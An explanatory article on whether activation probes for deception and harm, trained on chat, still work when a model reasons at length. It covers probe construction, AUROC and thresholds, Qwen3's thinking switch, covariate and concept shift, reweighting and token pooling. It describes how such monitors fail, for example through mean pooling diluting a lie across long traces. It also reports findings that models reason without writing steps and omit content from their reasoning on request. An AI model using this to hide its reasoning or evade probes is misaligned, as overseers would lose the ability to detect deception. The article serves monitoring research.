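# Do activation probes for deception and harm transfer between chat and reasoning modes?

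## Probes, steering vectors and what changes when a model starts to reason

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal numbers, called activations, to guess whether the model is doing something such as lying or helping with a dangerous task. Researchers train most probes on ordinary chat, where the model answers straight away. Many of the models that developers now want to monitor write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and often call programs along the way. To find out whether a probe trained on chat still works in this setting, researchers need to test whether it still ranks bad cases above innocent ones, and whether its alarm threshold still produces the same rates of hits and false alarms.

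### Activations and layers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Within each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward step transforms each token's vector separately, and both steps add their results to the vector. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a much-studied open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers. A 100-token answer therefore produces 3,200 activations, so anyone building a probe has to choose a layer and a way to combine activations across tokens (pooling).

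These models use causal attention, so a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts that share their first 200 tokens therefore have the same activations over those tokens, however they continue. This determines where in a conversation a change of mode can first make a difference.

### Building a linear probe

Suppose the aim is to detect deception. A researcher collects answers, labels each one y = 1 (deceptive) or y = 0 (honest), runs the model over the texts and records the activation h at the chosen layer. The probe is a weight vector w and a single number b, and its score is

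s = w·h + b.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and picks the w and b that minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the examples. It usually also adds a penalty on the size of w. With 4,096 dimensions and a few hundred examples, many weight vectors separate the training set perfectly, and the penalty helps choose among them.

The resulting probe needs only one dot product per token, far less compute than having a second model read the transcript. Its weakness is that w picks up whatever separates the two sets of examples. If the deceptive answers were also longer or more formal, w will partly detect length or formality, and testing it on more text of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

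### Building a steering vector

A steering vector comes from the same sort of data and serves to change behaviour. The simplest recipe takes the difference between the class means,

v = mean(h | y = 1) − mean(h | y = 0),

and adds it back while the model is generating: h′ = h + αv, at one or more layers. The strength α is a matter of trial. Too little does nothing and too much produces garbled text. A negative α pushes the other way, and a variant removes the direction altogether by subtracting from h its component along v.

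The same v can also be used as a probe, with v·h as the score, but it generally points in a different direction from w. This is because logistic regression gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons. For two Gaussian clouds with a shared covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier is w = Σ⁻¹v, which points the same way as v if the clouds are equally spread in every direction, but generally not otherwise. An accurate probe may still fail as a steering vector, because accuracy requires only a correlation between activations and label, while steering works only if the direction has a causal effect on the output.

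### Ranking and alarms

In this hypothetical example, a probe scores nine answers, four deceptive and five honest, and flags any answer that scores above 0. The middle column below gives the scores in chat. The right-hand column shows what they would be if a change of setting raised every score by 1.2 and had no other effect.

| | In chat | Every score 1.2 higher |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 3.0, 2.0, 1.0, −0.5 | 4.2, 3.2, 2.2, 0.7 |
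| Honest answers | 1.5, −0.2, −1.0, −2.0, −3.0 | 2.7, 1.0, 0.2, −0.8, −1.8 |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Recall at threshold 0 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| False-positive rate at threshold 0 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

Recall is the share of bad cases that the alarm catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Both depend on the threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability, independent of any threshold, that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores above a randomly chosen honest one. There are 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs here, and the deceptive answer scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

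Raising every score by the same amount doesn't change how any pair of cases is ranked, so AUROC stays at 0.85 while false alarms triple. A researcher who reported only AUROC would record a perfect transfer, while the person on call would switch the monitor off because of the false alarms. Moving the threshold completely fixes the failure in the right-hand column, but it can't fix a probe that has stopped ranking bad cases above innocent ones.

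### Three things that go by the name of "mode"

Papers on this subject compare "chat" with "reasoning" and mean at least three different comparisons by it.

The cleanest comparison uses one set of weights with a thinking switch. Qwen3, a family of open models that Alibaba released in 2025, is the standard example. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training stage named Thinking Mode Fusion, in which the developers fine-tuned a model that already reasoned on a mixture of samples with and without reasoning. Only the flagship models went through that stage. The smaller ones acquired both modes by distillation from the flagships, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains. A user can select the mode by typing a flag into the message, and a developer can select it by setting an argument of the chat template, the fixed formatting that turns a conversation into tokens.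 With thinking off, the template starts the model's turn with an empty reasoning block, which is just an opening and a closing marker, and the model has learned to answer directly after it. The Qwen team also found that the fused model could answer from a half-finished reasoning trace, though they had never trained it to.

For Qwen3, that empty block is the only difference in the input. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compares the two versions of the input and confirms, over 541 prompts and four model sizes, that the user's prompt starts at the same position in both. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations on the user's prompt are identical with thinking on and off. A probe that reads only the user's prompt would give the same score in both modes, and any shift begins in the model's own turn.

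Not every switchable model offers this convenience. A typed flag changes the activations from the flag onward. Nemotron-Cascade, a reasoning model from Nvidia, uses flags in the user's turn and omits the empty block. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) explains that this made switching more reliable in early experiments, but gives no numbers. According to the template survey in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B with thinking on carry a reasoning setting even earlier, in the system turn. That turn comes before the user's first message, so the activations on the prompt can change too.

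Other papers compare sibling models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is Meta's chat model, built from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, made a reasoning model from the same base by fine-tuning it on traces from its much larger model R1. The two models share an architecture but have different final weights, so even identical text produces different activations in each. A probe trained on one model and applied to the other therefore has to work despite the difference in training as well as the change in the text. The comparison also has a confound that matters particularly for harm, because Meta trained its chat model to refuse dangerous requests and DeepSeek's model never had that training. A harm probe may fail to transfer because of this difference rather than because of reasoning.

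Researchers can make a reasoning-only model skip its reasoning. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to open the reasoning block, insert the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking.", and close it. Because the model then answers after a thought it did not write, this is probably a poor substitute for ordinary chat mode.

The last comparison is between two versions of the same conversation, one where the chat template keeps the earlier reasoning and one where it deletes it. Deleting saves space, and Qwen3's template does it by default for earlier turns. Qwen3.8-27B's template has a preserve_thinking argument. When the template deletes the reasoning, the model at turn three sees its earlier answers without the reasoning that led to them. The context is therefore different, even though the weights and the reasoning switch are the same. This can mislead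 anyone who scores logged conversations later, because passing the log through the template again drops the old reasoning, and the activations on the old answers then differ from those the model computed when it wrote them.

| | Thinking switch | Sibling models | Elided reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Qwen3, thinking on or off | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its R1 distillation | Qwen3 in a conversation of several turns |
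| Weights | Same | Different | Same |
| Earliest point where activations can differ | The model's turn, the flag or the system turn, depending on the template | The first token | The first deleted trace |
| Other differences mixed in | Few | All the rest of the training | Few |

### What differs by the time the answer starts

Switching a model from chat to reasoning mode changes several things at once, even with the weights held fixed. The change in template tokens is the smallest, and the change in length is far larger. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, ran Qwen3-8B in both modes on MATH500 (competition mathematics), AIME24 (a harder American school competition) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They also ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older chat model with no thinking mode.

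| Average output length in tokens | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 4,384 | 958 | 703 |
| AIME24 | 11,395 | 4,062 | 1,729 |
| GPQA | 7,451 | 1,365 | 775 |

In chat mode, the first token of the answer comes right after the question, but in reasoning mode it may come thousands of tokens into the text, after a long stretch of the model's own writing that attention can draw on.

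Reasoning mode also changes the style of the output. On MATH500, Wang and colleagues counted 83,703 reflection words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" with thinking on and 646 with it off. After adjusting for output length, these words were still about 28 times as frequent in reasoning mode. Polished answers contain very little prose of this kind, so a probe trained on them has had few examples of it. Statisticians call a change in the inputs alone covariate shift.

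The correct label can also change between modes, and adjusting the probe's inputs doesn't fix that. In chat, the label applies to the answer, which is the only text the model produces. A reasoning model also produces a trace, which can disagree with the answer. The model may consider a lie in its trace and then answer truthfully, or list the dangerous steps of a request while working out why it will refuse. Whether such a trace counts as deceptive or harmful depends on what the monitor is for. A monitor meant to block bad outputs would use labels based on the answer, while one meant to give early warning of bad intentions would use labels based on the trace. Chat training doesn't settle this choice, because its labels cover only answers.

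### The switch leaks

Hybrid models, which have a thinking switch, often reason even in chat mode, although all of the above assumes they don't. Wang and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B to sort Qwen3's outputs into three classes: no reasoning, explicit reasoning (inside the reasoning block), and implicit reasoning (in the visible answer, with the reasoning block empty). Across three model sizes and the same three test sets, 92–100% of the outputs with thinking off were classified as implicit reasoning.

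That figure needs some discounting because the questions are in mathematics and science, where showing one's working is normal, and the paper's example prompt tells the model to reason step by step. An ordinary chat model given that instruction would also show its working, but the judge's table covers only Qwen3 models, so there is no baseline to subtract. Answer lengths and reflection words are slightly better evidence. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote shorter answers than Qwen3-8B with thinking off on all three test sets, and it used none of the reflection words, against 646, 184 and 616 for Qwen3-8B. However, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also an older and weaker model, which may explain some of the difference.

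The paper's best evidence is a controlled comparison in which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on 80,000 examples in three versions, with only reasoning samples, only direct answers, or a mixture of both. On MATH500, the mixed model with thinking off wrote an average of 2,971 tokens and used 64,622 reflection words in total, while the model trained only on direct answers averaged 430 tokens and used none. The gap was much smaller on AIME24 (854 tokens against 583, and a single reflection word). Mixing the modes in training can therefore cause reasoning to leak heavily into direct answers, but the amount varies even within mathematics.

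Answer format seems to matter at least as much. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports how often models wrote out explicit inference with thinking off, using GPT-5.5 as judge:

| Explicit inference with thinking off | True/false | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.3% | 49.3% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 37.1% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.2% | 68.7% | 99.7% |

This largely explains the 92–100%. Qwen3 mostly gives a bare "true" or "false" when asked for one, but it writes out its reasoning on open questions regardless of the switch setting. A "chat" training set of true/false statements therefore contains almost no reasoning, while a set of open-ended answers from the same model, with the same switch setting, may contain a lot. If a probe trained on the open-ended set does well on reasoning traces, that may be partly because its training data already included reasoning.

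Wang and colleagues found that the leak shrank when they used more training data (140,000 examples worked best), included a larger share of direct answers, used different questions for the two modes, and taught the model to reason before teaching it to switch modes. Their combined recipe, which gives up the separate questions to allow more data, cut reflection words on MATH500 with thinking off from 5,917 to 522 and left accuracy at about 63%. But on MMLU-STEM, a broad set of science and technology questions, accuracy with thinking off fell from 81% to 61% as the answers shrank from 2,014 tokens to 957. This contradicts the paper's summary that accuracy holds up, and the leaked reasoning had apparently been helping the model answer correctly.

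In a follow-up, *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) blame the architecture. They argue that training for one mode interferes with the other because both run through the same feed-forward weights. They gave each layer two feed-forward blocks, one per mode, and kept attention shared. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, this design produced 0.35 reflection words per answer on AIME24 with thinking off, compared with 6.01 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, and raised accuracy from 35% to 45%. If they are right, this is encouraging for probes, because shared weights are the main reason to expect a direction learned in one mode to exist in the other at all. A model with separate pathways would give less reason to expect this.

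The same paper reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, officially a non-thinking release, averaged 9,932 tokens per answer on AIME24. A model's name is therefore not good evidence of its mode when comparing models from the same family.

### Why the question has become pressing

For the last couple of years, the most convenient way to monitor a reasoning model has been to read its reasoning. On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models before release, reported that this is becoming less dependable. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties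 that monitorability depends on and found many of them weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes two of the measurements that directly concern written reasoning. Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this without being told.

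OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will continue to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale. It links better base models and some architecture changes to stronger reasoning without written steps, and links reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data to greater control over what the trace contains. The paper calls its measures of both abilities imperfect proxies.

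Turning thinking on or off controls where a model writes, but only loosely how much it reasons, so "mode" is an imprecise term. A hybrid model with thinking off may reason in its visible answer, and a frontier model may do forty minutes' worth of mathematics without writing any of it down. Any computation a model doesn't write down still has to pass through its activations, so probes are an obvious fallback, and some developers already run them in production.

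Most of the labelled data used to train probes is chat, largely because chat is easy to label. A researcher can instruct a model to lie in a two-sentence answer and know the right label in advance. But if the model considers lying, drops the idea and comes back to it during a ten-thousand-token reasoning trace, no particular token has an obvious label.

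## What covariate-shift theory predicts for a probe moved to another mode

Domain adaptation means moving a classifier from a setting with plenty of labels to one with few or none, and statisticians and machine-learning researchers studied it long before today's language models. Their theory distinguishes the ways a probe can fail when moved from chat to reasoning, which matters because a developer can repair some failures without new labels but needs them for others. The theory can't predict whether a particular probe will still work after the move.

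### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution of an activation h and its label y (1 for a bad case, 0 for an innocent one) splits into two factors:

p(h, y) = p(h) p(y | h).

Here p(h) is how often each activation turns up, and p(y | h) is the chance that a case with that activation is bad.

Covariate shift is a change only in p(h), the distribution of activations. Under covariate shift, the hesitant prose of reasoning traces makes some activations much more common than in chat, but a given activation is still as likely to come from a lie.

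Label shift is a change in the share of bad cases, p(y), while the activations within the bad and innocent classes are distributed as before. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that reasoning makes models less likely to deceive, which is a reason to expect label shift between modes. Suppose the rate of deception falls from 20% in chat to 5% in reasoning mode, and a probe catches 75% of lies and flags 10% of honest answers in both. Then 65% of its alarms are real in chat but only 28% in reasoning mode, although AUROC, recall and the false-positive rate are unchanged. Label shift multiplies the odds of deception by the same factor for every activation (about 0.21 here), so the ranking stays the same, and anyone who knows the new base rate can correct the probabilities. A real change of mode is unlikely to change only the base rate. The same paper found that the drop in deception can begin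 before the model has written any reasoning, so the activations must already differ by then.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | h) that a new base rate doesn't explain. For example, a chat probe might respond when the model represents the statement it is writing as false. Such a statement is usually a lie in a chat answer, but in a reasoning trace the model may write it down to test and reject it. The activation could be much the same in both places while the correct label differs.

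The type of shift also depends on whether the two modes share the same weights. If they are sibling models with different weights, the relation between activations and labels can change even if the relation between text and labels doesn't. This can still happen when one model switches thinking on or off, because a single activation only partly summarizes the text before it.

### Reweighting the chat data

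Pure covariate shift has an elegant remedy. Write S for chat (the source) and T for reasoning (the target), and let ℓ(g(h), y) be the loss of a probe g on one case. The probe's expected loss in reasoning mode, its target risk, is

R_T(g) = ∫ Σ_y ℓ(g(h), y) p_T(h) p(y | h) dh.

Multiplying and dividing by p_S(h) gives

R_T(g) = ∫ Σ_y ℓ(g(h), y) [p_T(h) / p_S(h)] p_S(h) p(y | h) dh = E_S[r(h) ℓ(g(h), y)],

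where r(h) = p_T(h) / p_S(h) is the density ratio. The right-hand side is an average over labelled chat cases, in which a case counts for more if its activation is typical of reasoning. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed training on data weighted like this. The derivation uses one p(y | h) for both modes, which is the covariate-shift assumption, and it needs chat to produce, at least occasionally, every activation that reasoning produces.

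Nobody has to estimate either density separately. Train a classifier on n_S chat activations and n_T reasoning activations to output c(h), the probability that an activation came from reasoning mode. Bayes' rule then gives

r(h) = (n_S / n_T) · c(h) / (1 − c(h)).

This step uses no deception or harm labels at all.

Weighting isn't always worthwhile. Tian (2024) builds on Shimodaira's analysis in *Lecture 3* to prove that if the model being fitted can express the true p(y | h), the true parameters minimise the expected log loss whatever p(h) is, so ordinary training would find them with enough data. A linear probe can rarely express the true p(y | h), so weights could in principle improve it. But probes often have more dimensions than training examples, and a hyperplane that classifies every chat example correctly will still do so after reweighting. In that case, the weights are probably more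 useful for estimating the probe's reasoning-mode error from held-out chat data than for retraining it.

### When the modes barely overlap

The formula breaks down when hardly any chat activations resemble reasoning activations. Suppose that of 1,000 chat cases, 990 have a weight of 0.1 and 10 have a weight of 90.1. The weights average exactly 1, as they should, and nothing looks wrong in the total. The usual check is the effective sample size,

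ESS = (Σr)² / Σr²,

which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) credits to Kong (1992). It equals the number of cases when all weights are equal, and approaches 1 when a single case dominates. Here it is 1,000² / (990 × 0.1² + 10 × 90.1²) = 1,000,000 / 81,190, or about 12. Ten cases carry 90% of the weight, and one mislabelled case among them would move the estimated error rate by nine percentage points.

*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) explains why this matters for any bounded loss. The average squared ratio controls how much the weighted loss varies, and a larger average square means a smaller effective sample. For two Gaussian clouds that have the same spread in every direction and centres Δ standard deviations apart, the average squared ratio is e^(Δ²), so a large sample of n cases has an effective size of about n·e^(−Δ²). The effective sample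 shrinks sharply even at separations where a classifier could tell the modes apart only moderately well.

| Distance between modes (standard deviations) | AUROC of the best mode classifier | Effective size of 1,000 chat cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 779 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 368 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.98 | Under 1 |

Chat and reasoning activations are probably among the worst cases in this table. In Qwen3, the first token of the answer follows either an empty reasoning block or a full one, and the model can attend directly to that difference. The reasoning that Wang and colleagues found in Qwen3's direct answers makes the two modes' text more alike, but even a faint trace of the template in the activations may let a classifier with 4,096 inputs tell the two modes apart.

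*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports this collapse on real data, though in separate safety classifiers that read text rather than in probes on a monitored model. Leong tried to adapt four classifiers to new kinds of harmful prompt. For three of them, logistic regression separated old from new embeddings perfectly, so every old case got a ratio near zero. Leong had clipped the ratios to between 0.1 and 10, a common precaution, so all 300 old cases ended up with the same weight of 0.1. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which would normally suggest that the reweighting was working well, but because the weights were equal, it had no effect.

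Compressing the embeddings to the 32 directions of greatest variance prevented the collapse for the two large classifiers in the test. For Llama Guard 3, the effective sample size fell to about 20, and the share of new cases whose true label was among those the adapted classifier allowed rose from 55.5% to 88.5%. This isn't clean evidence for covariate-shift correction, because the old cases were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the labels shifted too. Compression also weakens the theoretical justification, because even if p(y | h) is stable for the full activation, it may not be stable for a 32-number summary of it.

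Some of the apparent separation was overfitting. Leong randomly split embeddings from a single distribution into two groups and trained the same kind of classifier to tell them apart. On one of the smaller models, it reached 94% accuracy on its training data and an AUROC of 0.53 on held-out data. So at these dimensions, a mode classifier's high training accuracy is almost no evidence that the modes differ.

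### A bound on the error in the new mode

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, dropped the assumption that p(y | h) stays the same. For every probe g in a class of probes H, they proved that

ε_T(g) ≤ ε_S(g) + ½ d(S, T) + λ,

leaving aside a term for sampling error. The ε's are error rates at a fixed threshold, so the bound concerns the alarm and not the ranking.

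The source error ε_S(g) is the share of chat cases that the probe misclassifies. Two linear probes may disagree with each other at different rates in chat and in reasoning. Half the divergence d(S, T), which the paper writes with the subscript HΔH, is the largest gap between those two rates over all possible pairs of linear probes. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, chat plus reasoning, that any single linear probe can achieve.

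To prove the bound, let g* be the probe that achieves λ. In reasoning mode, g can be wrong only where g* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½ d more often in reasoning mode than in chat. In chat, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most ε_S(g) + ε_S(g*) of the time. Adding these terms gives the bound.

For a probe that changes mode, the bound is usually too loose to help. Suppose a linear classifier separates the modes perfectly, outputting 0 for chat and 1 for reasoning. It never disagrees in chat with a trivial probe that always outputs 0, and always disagrees with it in reasoning. Half the divergence is therefore 1, which puts the upper bound on the error rate above 100%. The sampling term is even larger, at about 11 for 4,096-dimensional activations and 10,000 unlabelled examples from each mode. Reducing it to 0.1 would take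 roughly 260 million examples from each.

The divergence doesn't determine the probe's actual error. If the change of mode moves every activation at right angles to the probe's weight vector, no score changes and the probe transfers perfectly. If it moves them along the weight vector, false alarms can triple, as they did in the earlier example where every score rose by 1.2. The divergence can be the same in both cases because it is calculated from the worst pair of probes, regardless of which probe the developer is using.

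λ is more informative. By its definition, no probe's two error rates can sum to less than λ, so

ε_T(g) ≥ λ − ε_S(g).

If the best joint probe's error rates on chat and reasoning add up to 30% (λ = 0.3), a chat probe that is wrong on 5% of chat cases must be wrong on at least 25% of reasoning cases. This does predict failure, but finding λ takes labelled reasoning data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that two domains with zero divergence may still not allow adaptation. In the extreme case, where the activations have the same distribution in both modes but every label flips, the divergence is 0, λ is 1, and a perfect chat probe is wrong on every reasoning case.

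A small λ is weak evidence that one probe can detect deception in both modes. If only 1% of cases in each mode are deceptive, a probe that never flags deception has an error of 1% in each mode, or 2% in total. Anyone measuring λ should therefore balance the classes first.

### When the direction rotates

Suppose that in chat, honest and deceptive activations form two round clouds with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that their centres lie 3 apart along some direction u. The best probe points along u. In reasoning mode the clouds are just as far apart, but along a direction that has rotated by an angle θ. The chat probe now picks up only 3 cos θ of the separation. The difference between the scores of a random deceptive case and a random honest one is Gaussian, with mean 3 cos θ and variance 2, so

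AUROC = Φ(3 cos θ / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is a special case of a textbook formula that Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use to analyse probe transfer.

| Rotation | AUROC of the chat probe in reasoning mode | Its recall with the threshold reset to flag 1% of honest cases | AUROC in either mode of a probe halfway between the two directions |
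|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.98 | 75% | 0.98 |
| 30° | 0.97 | 61% | 0.98 |
| 60° | 0.86 | 20% | 0.97 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 1% | 0.93 |

At the low false-alarm rate a busy monitor needs, a rotation of 60 degrees reduces the share of lies the probe catches from three in four to one in five, even with a new threshold. The AUROC is still 0.86, which many people would call decent transfer. Reweighting the chat data wouldn't help, because the chat labels follow the old rule however they are weighted. Past 90 degrees, the probe would rank honest cases above deceptive ones.

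The last column shows that one fixed probe could reach 0.93 in both modes, even when the two directions are perpendicular and the chat probe is useless in reasoning mode. A shared probe may therefore exist even when the chat probe fails to transfer.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found this pattern between kinds of lie. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes for ordinary truth and falsehood transferred well across five subject areas, from definitions to ethics. They scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to please the user, and on a set where the prompt asks for a dishonest persona and true statements count as lies. The probe trained on that last set scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance, as one might expect when the labels partly reverse. A single probe trained on all the sets did about as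 well on each as the best specialised probe. The paper didn't compare modes, so it shows only that a joint probe can work well even where specialised probes fail to transfer.

### Telling the shifts apart

Researchers have applied little of this theory to activation monitors, and even less to changes of mode. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) treats distribution shift as an empirical problem and names long contexts and multi-turn conversations as hard cases. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies a Ben-David-style bound to probes for human-named concepts, but it assumes covariate shift, which may not hold when a model starts to reason. A developer with a modest number of labelled reasoning cases can still run several tests.

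The mode classifier is the easiest check to run, since it needs no deception labels. If it can't tell the modes apart on held-out activations, any linear change in p(h) is probably small. If it can, p(h) has changed, but the deception probe may still work. The classifier can also easily detect something other than mode. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes probes on Qwen3-14B, with thinking off throughout, that appeared to recognise different kinds of reasoning but were recognising the format of the task. A fair comparison of chat with reasoning would use the same prompts in both modes and hold out whole prompts for testing.

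*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) tested probes that detect wrong medical answers in four small models, changing one thing at a time. Rewriting exam questions in the style of a patient, a clinical note or a casual message lowered AUROC by about 0.10 on average, and moving to unfamiliar medical specialties lowered it by about 0.03. Moving to another exam dataset lowered it by 0.12 or 0.21, depending on the dataset, and question format didn't explain the loss. An equivalent test for modes would change the template markers alone, then insert a reasoning trace before a fixed answer, and then let the model write its own answer.

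If the old probe fails on reasoning activations but one retrained on labelled reasoning activations works on held-out cases, the information survived and the old direction missed it. If both fail, the layer and token being probed may not carry the signal in linear form, or the labels may be poor. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, ran this test on two chat models after routine updates. Compressing the weights to lower precision rarely hurt the probes. Fine-tuning lowered the AUROC of frozen probes by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases, and affected harm probes more often than refusal probes. In a sample of 42 cases, retraining recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Probes that read the model's response also lost more than those that read the prompt (0.082 against 0.030), though that comparison included only 12 cases.

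Duan then repaired the frozen probes without labels by running the same inputs through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This restored all 111 cases that needed repair. The method might work between sibling models, but it's harder to apply when switching a model's thinking on or off, because the two modes produce different text and someone would first have to construct matching pairs.

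Improvement after retraining doesn't prove concept shift, because an imperfect linear probe can also improve when only p(h) has changed. Training one probe on both modes helps distinguish the two cases. If it matches the two specialised probes, a single linear rule is good enough for both modes. If it does worse, the rule has probably changed, though the gap can be small. In the table above, the shared probe scores 0.93 against 0.98 for the specialised probes, even when the two directions are perpendicular.

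The angle between the chat probe and the retrained one determines the result in the rotation example only because the noise there is equal in all directions. When the noise is unequal, probes that point in very different directions can still give similar scores. For example, suppose two probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10), and the activations they read have a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second. The weight vectors point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.98, but the probes' scores have a correlation of +0.98 because the second coordinate varies too little to affect them much.

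The correlation is the better measure. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte call it Mahalanobis cosine similarity, and compute it for probes a and b from the covariance matrix Σ of the new data:

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

Across several models, layers and subject areas, this similarity explained more than 93% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. The relationship was weaker when the reference probe was a difference of means, which is the usual way to compute a steering vector. The method needs a probe trained on labelled data from the new setting. Anyone who has such data can measure the old probe's AUROC directly, so the similarity is mainly useful for explaining a result.

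Both measures need a baseline, because two probes trained on different halves of the same chat data won't point in exactly the same direction either. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that judge whether a written reasoning trace reflects how the model reached its answer. All the existing detectors it tested lost at least 0.15 AUROC when moved to new domains, models or languages. But when a detector's verdicts changed between equivalent traces, more than 80% of the instability came from random seeds, not from the shift. An angle of 60 degrees between a chat probe and a reasoning probe is therefore evidence of rotation only if the angles between retrained chat probes are much smaller.

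## Where the signal sits in a reasoning trace and how token scores are combined

The theory above treated each case as a single activation, but a monitor must combine the scores of all the tokens in a text into one score. A short chat answer may have 200 tokens and a reasoning trace 10,000. A probe can be as accurate on each token of the trace as on chat tokens and still fail as a monitor, because the rule that combines the token scores behaves differently on longer texts.

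### Six pooling rules

Let s_j = w·h_j + b be the probe's score for token j in a text of n tokens. These are the usual ways of turning s_1 to s_n into one score:

| Rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Last token | s_n |
| Mean | (s_1 + … + s_n) / n |
| Exponential moving average | the highest e_j, where e_0 = 0 and e_j = α s_j + (1 − α) e_(j−1) |
| Attention | Σ_j a_j (v·h_j), where a_j = exp(q·h_j) / Σ_k exp(q·h_k) |
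| Maximum | the highest s_j |
| Rolling window | the highest average of m neighbouring scores, (s_(t−m+1) + … + s_t) / m |

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old tokens lose weight in the moving average. In the attention rule, training fits two vectors: q sets how much weight each token gets, and v sets what it contributes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows that attention takes little compute even over a long trace, because the monitor only has to keep two running sums, one for the numerator and one for the denominator, and update both as each token arrives.

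A developer also has to choose which tokens to pool. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found that template markers made up 53% of the tokens in their training examples for high-stakes situations. They excluded these markers, which were identical in both classes and diluted the signal. They also compared last-token, mean and attention pooling for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that the best method depended on the behaviour and the data.

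### What length does to each rule

Suppose a model plans a lie over twenty consecutive tokens, and a probe scores each of them 4 and every other token 0. The mean score is 80/200 = 0.4 in a 200-token chat answer and 80/4,000 = 0.02 in a 4,000-token reasoning trace. A threshold of 0.2 would catch the lie in the chat answer but miss it in the trace, even though the probe scored all twenty tokens correctly in both.

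The next table gives the scores under other rules. The attention score depends on the assumption that q·h_j is 5 higher on the twenty tokens than elsewhere, which gives each of them e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of an ordinary token.

| Rule | 200 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.00008 |
| Attention | 3.8 | 1.7 | 0.01 |
| Exponential moving average, α = 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
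| Rolling window of 10 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Last-token pooling gives a score of 4 if the text ends with the incriminating passage and 0 if it doesn't. Attention pooling only delays the dilution, because enough ordinary tokens will outweigh any fixed advantage given to the incriminating ones.

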